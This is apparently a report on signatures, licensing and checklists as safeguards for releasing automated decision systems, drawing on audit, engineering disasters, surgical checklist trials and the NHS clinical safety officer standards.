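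Large firms told the government that yearly renewal meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most of them would save money if the certificate were abolished, and a minority argued that it supported a sense of responsibility below senior management. But a manager who signs hundreds of similar certificates a year plausibly stops thinking about them. A release law should therefore require few signatures, perhaps only for new systems and for changes large enough to invalidate the earlier approval.

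The state could also vet the people who sign without a long delay. The PRA now decides 98% of senior manager applications within two months, according to the FCA.

### What people answer for, and to whom

Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to different kinds of accountability, which the studies of audit and banking mostly can't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had students perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action, but reliable instruments showed what was happening. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others had to answer for something narrower, such as how fast they responded, or for nothing in particular.

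Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Holding them accountable for speed did not help in the same way. The exercise was short and no careers were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a benefits office, but the direction probably does. Reviewers already tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, and an agency that judges them by the number of cases they close holds them accountable for speed. A signer whose manager cares mainly about the launch date is also being held accountable for speed.

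Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, found that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under certain conditions. They must know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. They must also not know the audience's view, because people who know it tend to adopt it. People who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own defence.

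These conditions count against the easiest kind of sign-off, in which a team finishes a claims system and then finds someone to approve it. An engineer who chose the system's threshold months ago and learns only in the last week that they must sign will probably defend the choice. An engineer who knows that the director wants to launch on Monday can probably guess what answer the director wants. It would be better to name the signer at the start and have someone outside the project question the signer. This is close to what the engineering boards mean by responsible charge, although the experiments give no reason to think the signer must hold an engineering licence.

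Lerner and Tetlock also found that people tend to judge better when they must explain how they reached a decision than when they answer only for its outcome. People who answer for the outcome are more inclined to stick with a failing choice in the hope of proving it right. There is also a statistical reason to hold signers accountable for how they decide. Suppose a careless signer has a 4% chance of approving a system that fails badly, a careful one has a 2% chance, and each approves one system a year. After ten years, about 18% of the careful signers have had at least one serious failure, while 66% of the careless ones have had none. A regulator that looked only at failures would therefore punish some careful signers and miss most careless ones. If it read a sample of the files each year and asked signers to explain them, it could find careless work before anyone was harmed. The people reading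 the files would need to know enough statistics to recognise a bad answer, or signers would learn to write impressive documents instead of doing careful work.

People also used to cite a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues in support of signatures. It reported that people were more honest when they signed at the top of a form than at the bottom. In its field study, car insurance customers who signed first declared about 2,400 more miles of driving, which would tend to raise their premiums. Some government agencies changed their forms as a result. In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, who included the original researchers, found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct replication with 1,235. The next year, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. These findings give designers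 of a release form no reason to expect the position of the signature line to make a difference, but they don't show that signatures are useless, since the dispute was mainly over where to put them.

### Signing defensively

Even if signing makes people more careful, they may be protecting themselves rather than the public. This is what the interviewees meant by a "cover your back" mentality in banks. When the PCAOB proposed its signature requirement, audit firms similarly predicted that partners would carry out unnecessary checks and consult colleagues more often to reduce their personal risk. Carcello, who co-wrote the British study, later helped build a theoretical model in which named partners collect more evidence, and report more cautiously, than is best.

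Medicine offers better evidence on the cost of liability. At the time of the study, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but family members treated in the same hospitals could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the two groups. It also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent more patients to civilian hospitals, where anyone could sue. The study estimated that inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and found no measurable harm to patients.

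Frakes and Gruber call this evidence suggestive. The outcomes they could measure might not reveal rare mistakes, and people on active duty are younger and fitter than most patients. Family members who sued had to sue the government, not the doctor. Doctors who risked paying damages themselves might be even more defensive, and engineers might be too. That is a reason to be cautious about Sharma's hope that malpractice suits will improve AI engineering.

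Some extra caution at release would be welcome. If a signer had held MiDAS back for two months to test its questionnaire on real claimants, the delay would have done little harm compared with the wrongful accusations. Caution does more harm when the signer can pass the risk to somebody else. In a claims system, the signer can easily do this by raising the threshold and leaving more cases to reviewers. A signer who answered only for the system's mistakes would have a personal reason to do so even if the reviewers made more mistakes on those cases than the system would, as in the invented benefits agency.

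A release law could remove that reason by making the signer responsible for the evidence on total errors and waiting times, including those of the reviewers. It could also borrow the "reasonable steps" standard used for British banks, so that a signer who had tested the system properly would not be punished for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

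## Do licences and checklists improve safety? Evidence from engineering and health care

A signer who takes every reasonable step may still know too little statistics to recognise a bad threshold. Supporters of a licence expect it to keep such people out of the job. A checklist is meant to catch oversights, since even an expert can forget to ask what happens to a claim on the day after its deadline. Researchers have tested both ideas in other fields, but much less often than the number of licences and checklists would suggest.

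### Midwives, electricians and dentists

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, states and some cities passed laws on midwives at different times and with different requirements. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences to estimate the effect of requiring a licence. Maternal mortality fell by 7–8%, and infant mortality may also have fallen slightly.

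In those decades, about 60 to 70 American mothers died for every 10,000 births, so the licence prevented roughly five deaths per 10,000 births. The estimate covers all mothers, including the many whom doctors attended. If midwives attended 40% of births, their patients faced the same risk as other mothers, and the licence affected only those patients, then deaths among them would have fallen by almost a fifth.

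This design is stronger than the before-and-after comparisons of audit signatures, because a general improvement in medicine would also have reduced deaths in places that had not yet changed their laws. A state may have improved its maternity care in other ways in the year it licensed midwives, but it is unlikely that every state did. Licensing also benefited from existing knowledge of how to prevent some of the deaths. Infection killed many mothers, and an examiner could check whether a midwife knew how to keep her hands and instruments clean.

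A modern study of midwives found a different result, but for a different kind of law, one that gave mothers more choice of who could attend them. Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study the effect of states beginning to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20–30%, and Kiser found little evidence that the laws affected the health of mothers or babies.

Licences for home repairs look less useful. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large website where homeowners hire electricians, plumbers and other workers. The data covered hundreds of job categories and more than a million requests for work posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. Customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether the website had verified a licence. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices,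 but their customers were no more satisfied, judging by their ratings and how often they used the website again.

Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. A homeowner can tell whether an electrician was late, but not whether the wiring is a fire hazard. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, avoided this problem by comparing the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more in those states.

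The dental study compared strict and less strict requirements among licensed dentists, while the midwifery study compared having a licence with having none. Together they suggest that a basic test of competence can help a lot when some practitioners lack essential knowledge, but that making the test harder may mostly raise prices. For people who approve claims systems, that would favour a modest examination over a long degree course, provided examiners can agree on what a competent signer must know.

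Customer reviews can't replace a licence here as they might for plumbers, because someone who claims unemployment benefit can't switch to an agency with a better fraud questionnaire.

### The missing study of engineers

No known study measures whether licensing engineers makes their designs safer. Economists have studied how licences affect engineers' pay, which is much easier to measure. Anderson and colleagues knew of no earlier econometric evidence on licensing and consumer safety in any occupation when they released *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, the 2016 version of their midwifery paper. *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010) noted how little empirical work there was on licensing and workplace accidents. It studied electricians' and plumbers' injuries at work, not whether the finished buildings were safe.

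Every state licenses engineers, so researchers cannot compare states that require a licence with states that don't. Serious structural failures are also rare, and investigators usually find several causes for each. People who argue about the engineering licence therefore rely mostly on individual disasters. A disaster can show how a safeguard failed, or where one was missing, but not how often the safeguard has worked.

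### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The two walkways that fell in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 had been through the full system of engineers' seals. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods attached to the ceiling, and each rested on the rods separately. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, one to hang the upper walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, because they then had to carry both walkways.

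The engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change, but nobody calculated whether the connections could carry the load. The engineers thought the fabricator would design the connections, while the fabricator thought the engineers had already done so. Federal investigators later found that even the original connections would have held only about 60% of the load the building code required.

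Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. Both had passed the examinations and had years of experience, but they failed to make a calculation that was well within their ability. Requiring a seal is meant to prevent such omissions as well as to keep out untrained people, and in this case it did not prevent the omission.

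The board's action still had some value, because two people were held responsible for the design by name and lost the right to practise in the state. Nobody faced either consequence over MiDAS. The case is also a good reason to treat changes as seriously as the original design. The new rods probably looked like a minor convenience, much as a new threshold or claim form might look to a busy software team.

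### The gas explosions in Massachusetts

On 13 September 2018, a crew working for Columbia Gas replaced an old gas main in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Devices called regulators reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to half a pound before the gas reached people's homes. How far they opened depended on the pressure in the main, measured through small sensing lines that were still attached to the old pipe. When the crew disconnected that pipe, the pressure in it fell, and the regulators opened until high-pressure gas flowed freely into the neighbourhood. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

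NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), a report by federal accident investigators, found that no professional engineer had to develop or review the gas project's plans because Massachusetts exempted public utilities from that requirement. The company's unlicensed field engineer drew up the plans without looking at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and knew little about why the lines mattered.

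The company did have a review process, which required two departments, Engineering and Construction, to approve every project. Its checklists let the engineering department decide which other departments should review the plans. The Meter and Regulation department had the maps of the sensing lines, but it never reviewed the plans because the field engineer, who lacked that department's knowledge of the lines, didn't think the project affected it.

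According to the NTSB, a review by every department, along with a professional engineer's seal, "would likely have identified the omission". This judgement is reasonable, but it combines two remedies. A licensed engineer might have asked where the sensing lines were, or might have sealed the plans without seeing the maps, especially if the same checklist required no other review. A review by the department with the maps could have caught the mistake regardless of who signed the plans.

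Besides the missing seal, several other precautions had failed. Until about four years earlier, a technician had watched the pressure gauge during this kind of work and could have acted quickly. The company could not explain why it had dropped the practice. Its monitoring centre in Ohio received the alarms but could not close any valves. The parent company had warned its subsidiaries about the danger in 2015, after a sensor problem in Kentucky, according to ENR. The investigators' final report gave "weak engineering management" as the probable cause and also blamed inadequate protection against excess pressure, according to NBC Boston (2019).

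Within four months, on 31 December 2018, the governor of Massachusetts signed an emergency law that requires a professional engineer's stamp on gas plans "that could pose a material risk to public safety". The state's utility regulator had to decide which plans those were, and it completed its rules only in September 2021, according to ACEC/MA, an association of engineering companies. The law shows that a legislature can override the industrial exemption for one kind of work without repealing it, though much of the difficulty lies in defining that work.

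In September 2019, the investigators urged 31 other states to end their exemptions for gas projects. The responses were mixed. Boykin reports that Vermont's public service department asked the state's utility commission to consider the earlier recommendations. APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve drawings that affect pipeline safety but denied that a licence was the only way to verify that knowledge. Utilities had a financial reason to object, since they would have to pay for the engineers. Their objection was still reasonable, because a gas specialist without a licence may know more about sensing lines than a licensed engineer from another branch.

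NSPE supported the recommendation but conceded that licensing would not prevent every accident and that unlicensed engineers were not necessarily incompetent. If some states end their exemptions and others keep them, researchers could compare errors in gas projects before and after each change, much as Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths. Major explosions are too rare for such a comparison, but damaged pipes and pressure alarms may be common enough.

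### Fire engineers after Grenfell

Britain is now trying to make fire engineering a licensed profession after the Grenfell Tower fire. In June 2017, fire spread through cladding added to the London block of flats in a recent refurbishment and killed 72 people. Exova, the project's fire engineering consultant, had written in a draft fire safety strategy that the changes would not make it easier for fire to spread over the outside of the building, but that a later version would confirm this. Exova never produced that version, and the work went ahead.

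Anyone in the UK may practise as a fire engineer. In September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that the law protect the profession and that an independent body register its members and regulate their conduct. It also recommended that a registered fire engineer produce a fire safety strategy for every higher-risk building. The owner would submit the strategy before construction or refurbishment, then have it reviewed and submit it again on completion. This is closer to a release signature than a general licence is, because each project would need a registered engineer's strategy at two fixed points.

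The UK government accepted these recommendations and, in *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025), promised a law under which only registered people could call themselves fire engineers or carry out restricted work. The main restricted task would be preparing the fire safety strategy. All current practitioners would have to prove their competence, however long they had worked.

Progress has been slow. By September 2026, the UK government had defined the knowledge a fire engineer needs, set up a board to guide the transition and offered universities £13 million for courses and research (*Progress report September 2026*, 2026). The requirement for a fire safety strategy from a registered engineer must wait until there are enough engineers. The government also admitted that it had wrongly said builders already had to submit a fire safety strategy. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell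 Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) gives 31 December 2029 as the target for regulating the profession, more than twelve years after the fire.

Britain is paying for the courses before it makes the licence compulsory. The delay is frustrating, but the order makes sense, since few candidates took the American software engineering licensing examination. A government that wanted licensed signers for benefits systems would probably also have to pay for training first, or start with a small number of systems.

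As well as relying on fire engineers, the inquiry wanted a senior manager of the lead designer to state that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. It also wanted a director or senior manager of the main contractor to give a personal undertaking about the finished building. The government accepted both ideas but has not yet put either into law. As of September, it was still considering how to make senior people in these firms more accountable, and had paused work on a voluntary scheme.

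### Surgical checklists

The evidence on surgical checklists is much better than the evidence on engineering licences. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and they confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient, that they have given antibiotics on time and that no sponges are missing.

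*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) recorded outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India, England and the United States. It covered 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. With about 56 deaths before and 32 after, the statistical evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The study also had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching them.

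Hospitals in Ontario then adopted checklists on a much larger scale. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not the halving seen in the eight hospitals.

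Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Deaths there were already less than half as common as in the eight hospitals before those hospitals adopted their checklist. The largest fall in the earlier study was in poorer countries, where teams might have been missing basic precautions that Canadian hospitals took routinely. This explains part of the difference, but complications in Ontario hardly fell at all, even though they were common enough for an improvement to show.

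Another explanation, which the surgeon Lucian Leape gave in an editorial published with the Ontario study, is that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. The province made hospitals publish how often they used it, and they reported almost perfect compliance. In the eight hospitals, by contrast, local leaders had introduced the checklist to their colleagues with help from the researchers. Leape also thought three months was too short for teams to change how they worked.

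Observations elsewhere make his explanation plausible. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed 100% compliance with the part before the first cut. No team completed every item, and the average team completed about four of the 13. But nobody made the same observations across Ontario, so poor use there remains an inference. It is also convenient for the checklist's supporters, who can explain any disappointing result by saying people didn't use it properly.

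Two later studies had comparison groups. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015). Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues studied South Carolina, where hospitals could join a long programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their staff (*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, 2017). Deaths fell at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose slightly at the others.

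| Where | How hospitals adopted the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Local leaders, with the researchers' help | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Across the province, with public reporting of compliance | 0.71% | 0.65% (not significant) |
| Norway, two hospitals | Department by department, in random order | 1.6% | 1.0% (not significant) |
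| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | Voluntary programme with training | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | Did not complete the programme | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The death rates can't be compared between rows because the studies covered different operations and counted deaths over different periods. Hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme may be better run than those that don't, so the South Carolina result probably overstates the checklist's benefit. But the Norwegian study is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that a checklist can prevent complications when staff go through it. Ontario's results show that a government can't count on that benefit just by requiring hospitals to adopt a checklist.

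For a claims system, this is a reason not to judge agencies by how many completed checklists they file. An agency could tick "enough reviewers in post" when it has too few, just as a surgical team can tick an item it skipped. It would be better for the signer to go through the list in a meeting with the people who will review the cases, since they are the most likely to know if the staffing figure is out of date. The gas company's checklist failed partly because it let one department leave out people with this kind of knowledge. An inspector could also attend a few of these meetings unannounced, as the observers in Texas attended operations.

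### Checklists for AI teams

Researchers studying checklists in AI have mostly asked developers what they think of them. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Many said that fairness work depended on individuals who pursued it on their own initiative, which sometimes hurt their careers. A checklist could give these people something official to point to when they raised a problem. The practitioners also worried that teams would treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and that it would fail if it didn't fit how they already worked or if managers rewarded only speed.

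Much the same conditions seem to have mattered in surgery, and the practitioners described them before anyone had used the checklist. But the study can't show whether the checklist would make a system fairer, because the researchers designed it with practitioners but did not test it on finished products.

*Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 23 machine learning engineers were given a task with a problematic dataset. Some also received a datasheet, a structured document that describes where the data came from and its limits. Those engineers were more likely to notice the ethical problems. The result gives some support to the deployment checklist's requirement for written evidence, although noticing a problem in an exercise is much easier than delaying a launch because of it.

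Teams may now want a language model to check the paperwork, but even today's models can't tell from a document alone whether an agency really hired the reviewers it listed. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tried using a model in 2024 to check the checklist that authors must complete about their own papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70% of the authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful. But the researchers could also get better marks from it by inventing justifications without improving the paper. Today's models are far more capable and would probably catch more of these inventions.

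No known study has compared the errors of AI systems released with and without a checklist. Most AI checklist items also lack the kind of evidence that supports surgical ones. Doctors knew from earlier research that antibiotics given at the right time prevent infections, so the surgical checklist only had to make sure that teams gave them. Nobody has comparable evidence that, for example, rehearsing a shutdown reduces the harm a claims system does.

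A government with several agencies could test a checklist fairly cheaply by copying the Norwegian design. It would introduce the checklist to one agency at a time, in random order, and have outsiders record wrong decisions and waiting times at every agency throughout, including those that don't have the checklist yet.

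## Clinicians who already sign for software in the English NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has had a rule much like the proposed one since 2009. Before a hospital uses health software, a named clinician is supposed to approve a written assessment of how it might harm patients. This clinician, the clinical safety officer (CSO), must be registered with a professional body. No other known rule comes as close to requiring a licensed professional's signature on an automated decision system, although the licence is for medicine, nursing or another caring profession, not engineering.

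The rule consists of two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, such as the trusts that run England's hospitals. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer (CSO). The standards cover any product that "provides electronic information for health and social care purposes", according to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025). This includes systems that rank emergency patients, electronic records and even some clerical software, whether or not medical device law also applies. Later guidance limits the standards to products that affect patients' direct care in real time or near real time, a condition that the original text does not contain.

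### From hazard log to approval

Both standards set out much the same steps. The manufacturer of the invented triage device for emergency departments would start a hazard log, a list of the ways the device could contribute to harm. One entry might be that patients on whom the device abstains drop to the bottom of the nurse's screen. The team rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. It might rate this one 4 on a five-point scale, because one of those patients could be having a heart attack. The manufacturer then corrects the screen, tests the change, and lowers the rating to 2. The log should show both ratings and the evidence for the lower one.

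The manufacturer then assembles its evidence into a clinical safety case and summarises it in a clinical safety case report, which its CSO approves. The report has to argue that the product is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) compares a safety case to the discussion in a research paper, which explains how far the findings support the conclusion. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. The team must show that it has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them, not only that it followed certain technical standards.

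The hospital repeats the assessment for its own circumstances. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation that deploys the product needs its own. The hospital's log might include a hazard that the manufacturer could not assess, for example that the instructions call for two nurses at night and the hospital has one. The hospital could hire another nurse, switch the device off at night or accept longer waits, and its CSO would have to judge whether the report justified the choice. Medical device law largely does not regulate the hospital's staffing, so this second assessment fills a gap. It also has to cover later updates and the eventual removal of the software.

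Sujan and colleagues planned a safety case for an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a likely cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of these cases. A Danish trial had found that the software recognised cardiac arrests better than operators did, but that its alerts did not significantly improve operators' recognition. A safety case based only on the software's accuracy would therefore have overstated the benefit to patients. The system was for the ambulance service in Wales, so the developer also had to show that it could handle calls in Welsh, although there were few such calls to train it on.

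The CSO's approval does not release the system. Flashman (2026) notes in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* that the organisation must also document what remaining risk it is prepared to accept on its patients' behalf. The policy of RDaSH, a trust in the north of England, lists the duty to nominate a CSO alongside the duty to authorise the deployment, "accepting any residual clinical risk on behalf of the organisation". The CSO can withhold approval of the report, but it is less clear what happens if the managers want to deploy the system anyway.

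### What the officer must be, and what the signature means

A clinical safety officer (CSO) must hold "current registration with an appropriate professional body relevant to their training and experience", as quoted in Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025). NHS England, which leads the health service, adds in *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* that the officer must be a senior clinician. The officer also needs training in clinical safety, but Oskrochi and colleagues report that this typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in self-guided online modules.

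A senior clinician has at least as much training as an American professional engineer, but that training may be in the wrong subject for judging software, as a structural engineer's would be. A senior nurse with 12 hours of safety training probably knows what happens on a ward when patients wait too long, but may not know whether nine missed emergencies among 3,600 patients is good enough evidence for a threshold.

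Descriptions of what the signature means also differ. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that CSOs "provide clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". *The Clinical Safety Officer*, by the consultancy Safehand, describes a narrower duty, in which the officer signs the documents and checks that a suitable process exists and that people have followed it. Safehand adds that, contrary to what people often say, the organisation's top management is accountable for clinical safety, and CSOs are not personally accountable for it.

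Yet Safehand also considers the registered clinician's approval one of the standards' main strengths. It says the approval adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes clinicians think hard about a product that looks too risky. The two statements are compatible, because a professional body could presumably discipline a clinician for signing a careless report even if the trust answered for the harm. But Safehand works in this field, and its description of how signing feels may not reliably indicate how carefully most officers read the file.

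The standards are also less binding than some guidance suggests. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance legally required and tells organisations not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards. But NHS England explains that health and care bodies still only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. In English law this usually means taking a standard seriously and having a good reason to depart from it. Parliament has since provided for a stricter duty, replacing "have regard to" with "must comply" from July 2025 and making it possible to bind software suppliers too from February 2026. NHS England says future revisions of the standards are likely to use these powers.

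### Most systems have no safety case on file

No national body checks whether organisations follow the standards, so until 2025 nobody knew how many did. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests, which public bodies must answer, to 239 NHS organisations. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that ten trusts use counts as ten deployments, because each trust needs its own assessment.

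| Safety case reports on file | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's (fully assured) | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. In the median organisation, 25.6% of deployments were fully assured. Thirteen organisations had both reports for everything they used, and sixteen had no assessment on record for anything.

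Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reported that more than 10,000 technologies lacked any documented assurance. The researchers extrapolated that figure from the 5,982 reported by organisations with usable records, assuming that the other deployments were similar. Those deployments may well be worse, since 35 organisations never replied and some that did had no central register of clinical systems.

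Some of the missing reports must exist in suppliers' files. One organisation said it did not ask for the manufacturer's report when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default, and it did not record whether they had. A trust is less likely to mislay an assessment that its own CSO wrote, but only about 22% of deployments had one. For the rest, the organisation using the software had no record that its own officer had approved it.

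Trusts also disagreed about what to count. One reported 1,115 deployments and others only three, and one organisation thought the standards covered just its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). An organisation that counts narrowly will tend to look more compliant. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that the true gap is wider than their figures suggest. They are probably right about the number of systems, but many of the uncounted ones may matter little to patients.

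The researchers did not assess the quality of the reports that existed. They know of reports that were lightly edited templates or copies from another organisation, and of others that nobody had updated after the software changed. Two of the four work for the company Curistica, one as head of safety and the other as founder and safety officer, so they may gain from tougher rules. But the figures came from NHS organisations, which had no obvious reason to make themselves look bad.

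The CSO's report usually stays inside the trust because nobody else asks for it, whereas a Canadian city may ask for an engineer's seal before it issues a building permit. There are partial exceptions, such as one set of supplier requirements under which NHS England refuses to recognise a company as compliant until it has a CSO. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) say in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many clinicians don't know about the duties, and that this became clear when NHS England wrote to practitioners about AI tools that listen to consultations. The problem is old. *Standard bearers*, published by Digital Health News about a decade ago, reports a workshop for safety officers which suggested that adoption of the standards was slow.

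### Nineteen hours for each system

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in the journal BMJ Innovations, called *Unfit for the future?*, which used the organisations' written comments and new figures on staffing. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, lists the four causes of non-compliance that they identified:

- staff understood the standards poorly;
- organisations had immature governance and oversight;
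- the processes for assessing software were ineffective;
- organisations treated the CSO's work as an addition to somebody's existing job.

A few organisations refused to answer the original request, citing crime prevention or health and safety, which suggests they did not know what clinical safety meant. The comments were too brief to show which cause matters most, but the researchers think each makes the others worse.

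The fourth cause can be put in numbers. On average, a trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time CSOs. If a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, the trust has 2,080 hours of CSO time. The average trust reported about 107 deployments, which leaves roughly 19 hours a year for each. In that time the officer has to assess new systems, review updates, follow up incidents and chase suppliers for missing documents.

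This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of replies. The average of 107 systems covers the 134 trusts that counted them, and a few very high counts raise it. The median trust had 49 systems, which would leave 42 hours for each if it also had 1.3 officers. But the written comments suggest that the staffing figure is too high, since CSOs typically had other substantial duties. Another 22 organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on the standards. Eleven had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who may have the authority to stop a launch but has little time to read a hazard log.

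Large organisations seem to have the most trouble keeping up with assurance. Oskrochi and colleagues found that the average organisation had fully assured 34.7% of its deployments, twice the rate of 17.3% across all deployments. The two figures can differ this way only if organisations with many systems tended to have lower rates. That could be because their officers lacked time, or because organisations that keep careful records count more minor systems.

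The average trust has no assessment of its own for about 83 of its 107 deployments. If a proper assessment took 60 hours, an invented figure, the backlog would be nearly 5,000 hours of work. The trust's officers would need about two years and five months to clear it if they did nothing else, but a temporary team could do it. Without one, the officers have to choose between assessing old systems and new ones. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, told Digital Health News that trusts are adding technology faster than they are adding people to assess it.

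Jeeves's council has argued that software which has run for many years without trouble probably carries less risk, which would justify starting with the new systems. Oskrochi and colleagues object that some faults stay hidden for years. From 2009 to 2016, errors in how one supplier's software for family doctors matched medical codes produced wrong scores in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. The errors affected up to 270,000 people. A trust that reviews an old system only after an incident could miss a fault like this for just as long. But a safety case could have missed this error too, since a general review of hazards might never have checked the codes.

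A law limited to automated decision systems would require far fewer signatures than the NHS standards, which cover almost any software used in care. At a benefits agency with three such systems, one full-time signer could spend more than 500 hours a year on each.

### Whether an officer's approval prevents harm

No known study compares the harm done by systems with and without a CSO's approval. NHS England says the standards help organisations find and reduce clinical risks, but its account of the review gives no measurements. The survey can't show whether approval reduces harm, because a missing document doesn't prove that a system has hurt anyone. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that a lack of reported harm doesn't prove that a system is safe. Staff often work around software problems without reporting them, and investigators may attribute the harm to another part of a patient's care.

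Trusts could help settle the matter by clearing their backlogs in random order, much as the Norwegian hospitals introduced the surgical checklist, and by looking for incidents as carefully in the systems still waiting as in those already cleared.

Little evidence shows how CSOs use their power to withhold approval. No public case is known in which a CSO's refusal stopped a release, though a CSO could easily refuse in private before the trust announced a release date. Oskrochi and colleagues don't mention a professional body disciplining any CSO over a safety case.

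NHS England imposed two delays that did become public. It held back new patient record software at hospitals in York and Scarborough and at Sherwood Forest, according to a Health Service Journal report summarised by the charity Patient Safety Learning. Several sources said NHS England feared disruption to planned treatment and emergency care while national leaders were trying to meet annual targets. Hospitals in Nottingham had declared a critical incident after going live with the same supplier's system. The trusts presumably had CSOs, but NHS England had power over the timetable and made the decision.

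### NHS England's review

NHS England is now reviewing both standards. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, CSOs and other experts. Every group wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and none found an existing standard that could replace them. Participants widely supported lighter rules for low-risk products, which would give officers more time for the dangerous ones. The groups also wanted proper coverage of AI and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

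NHS England says a public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It has promised a report on the responses, but appears not to have published one by early December.

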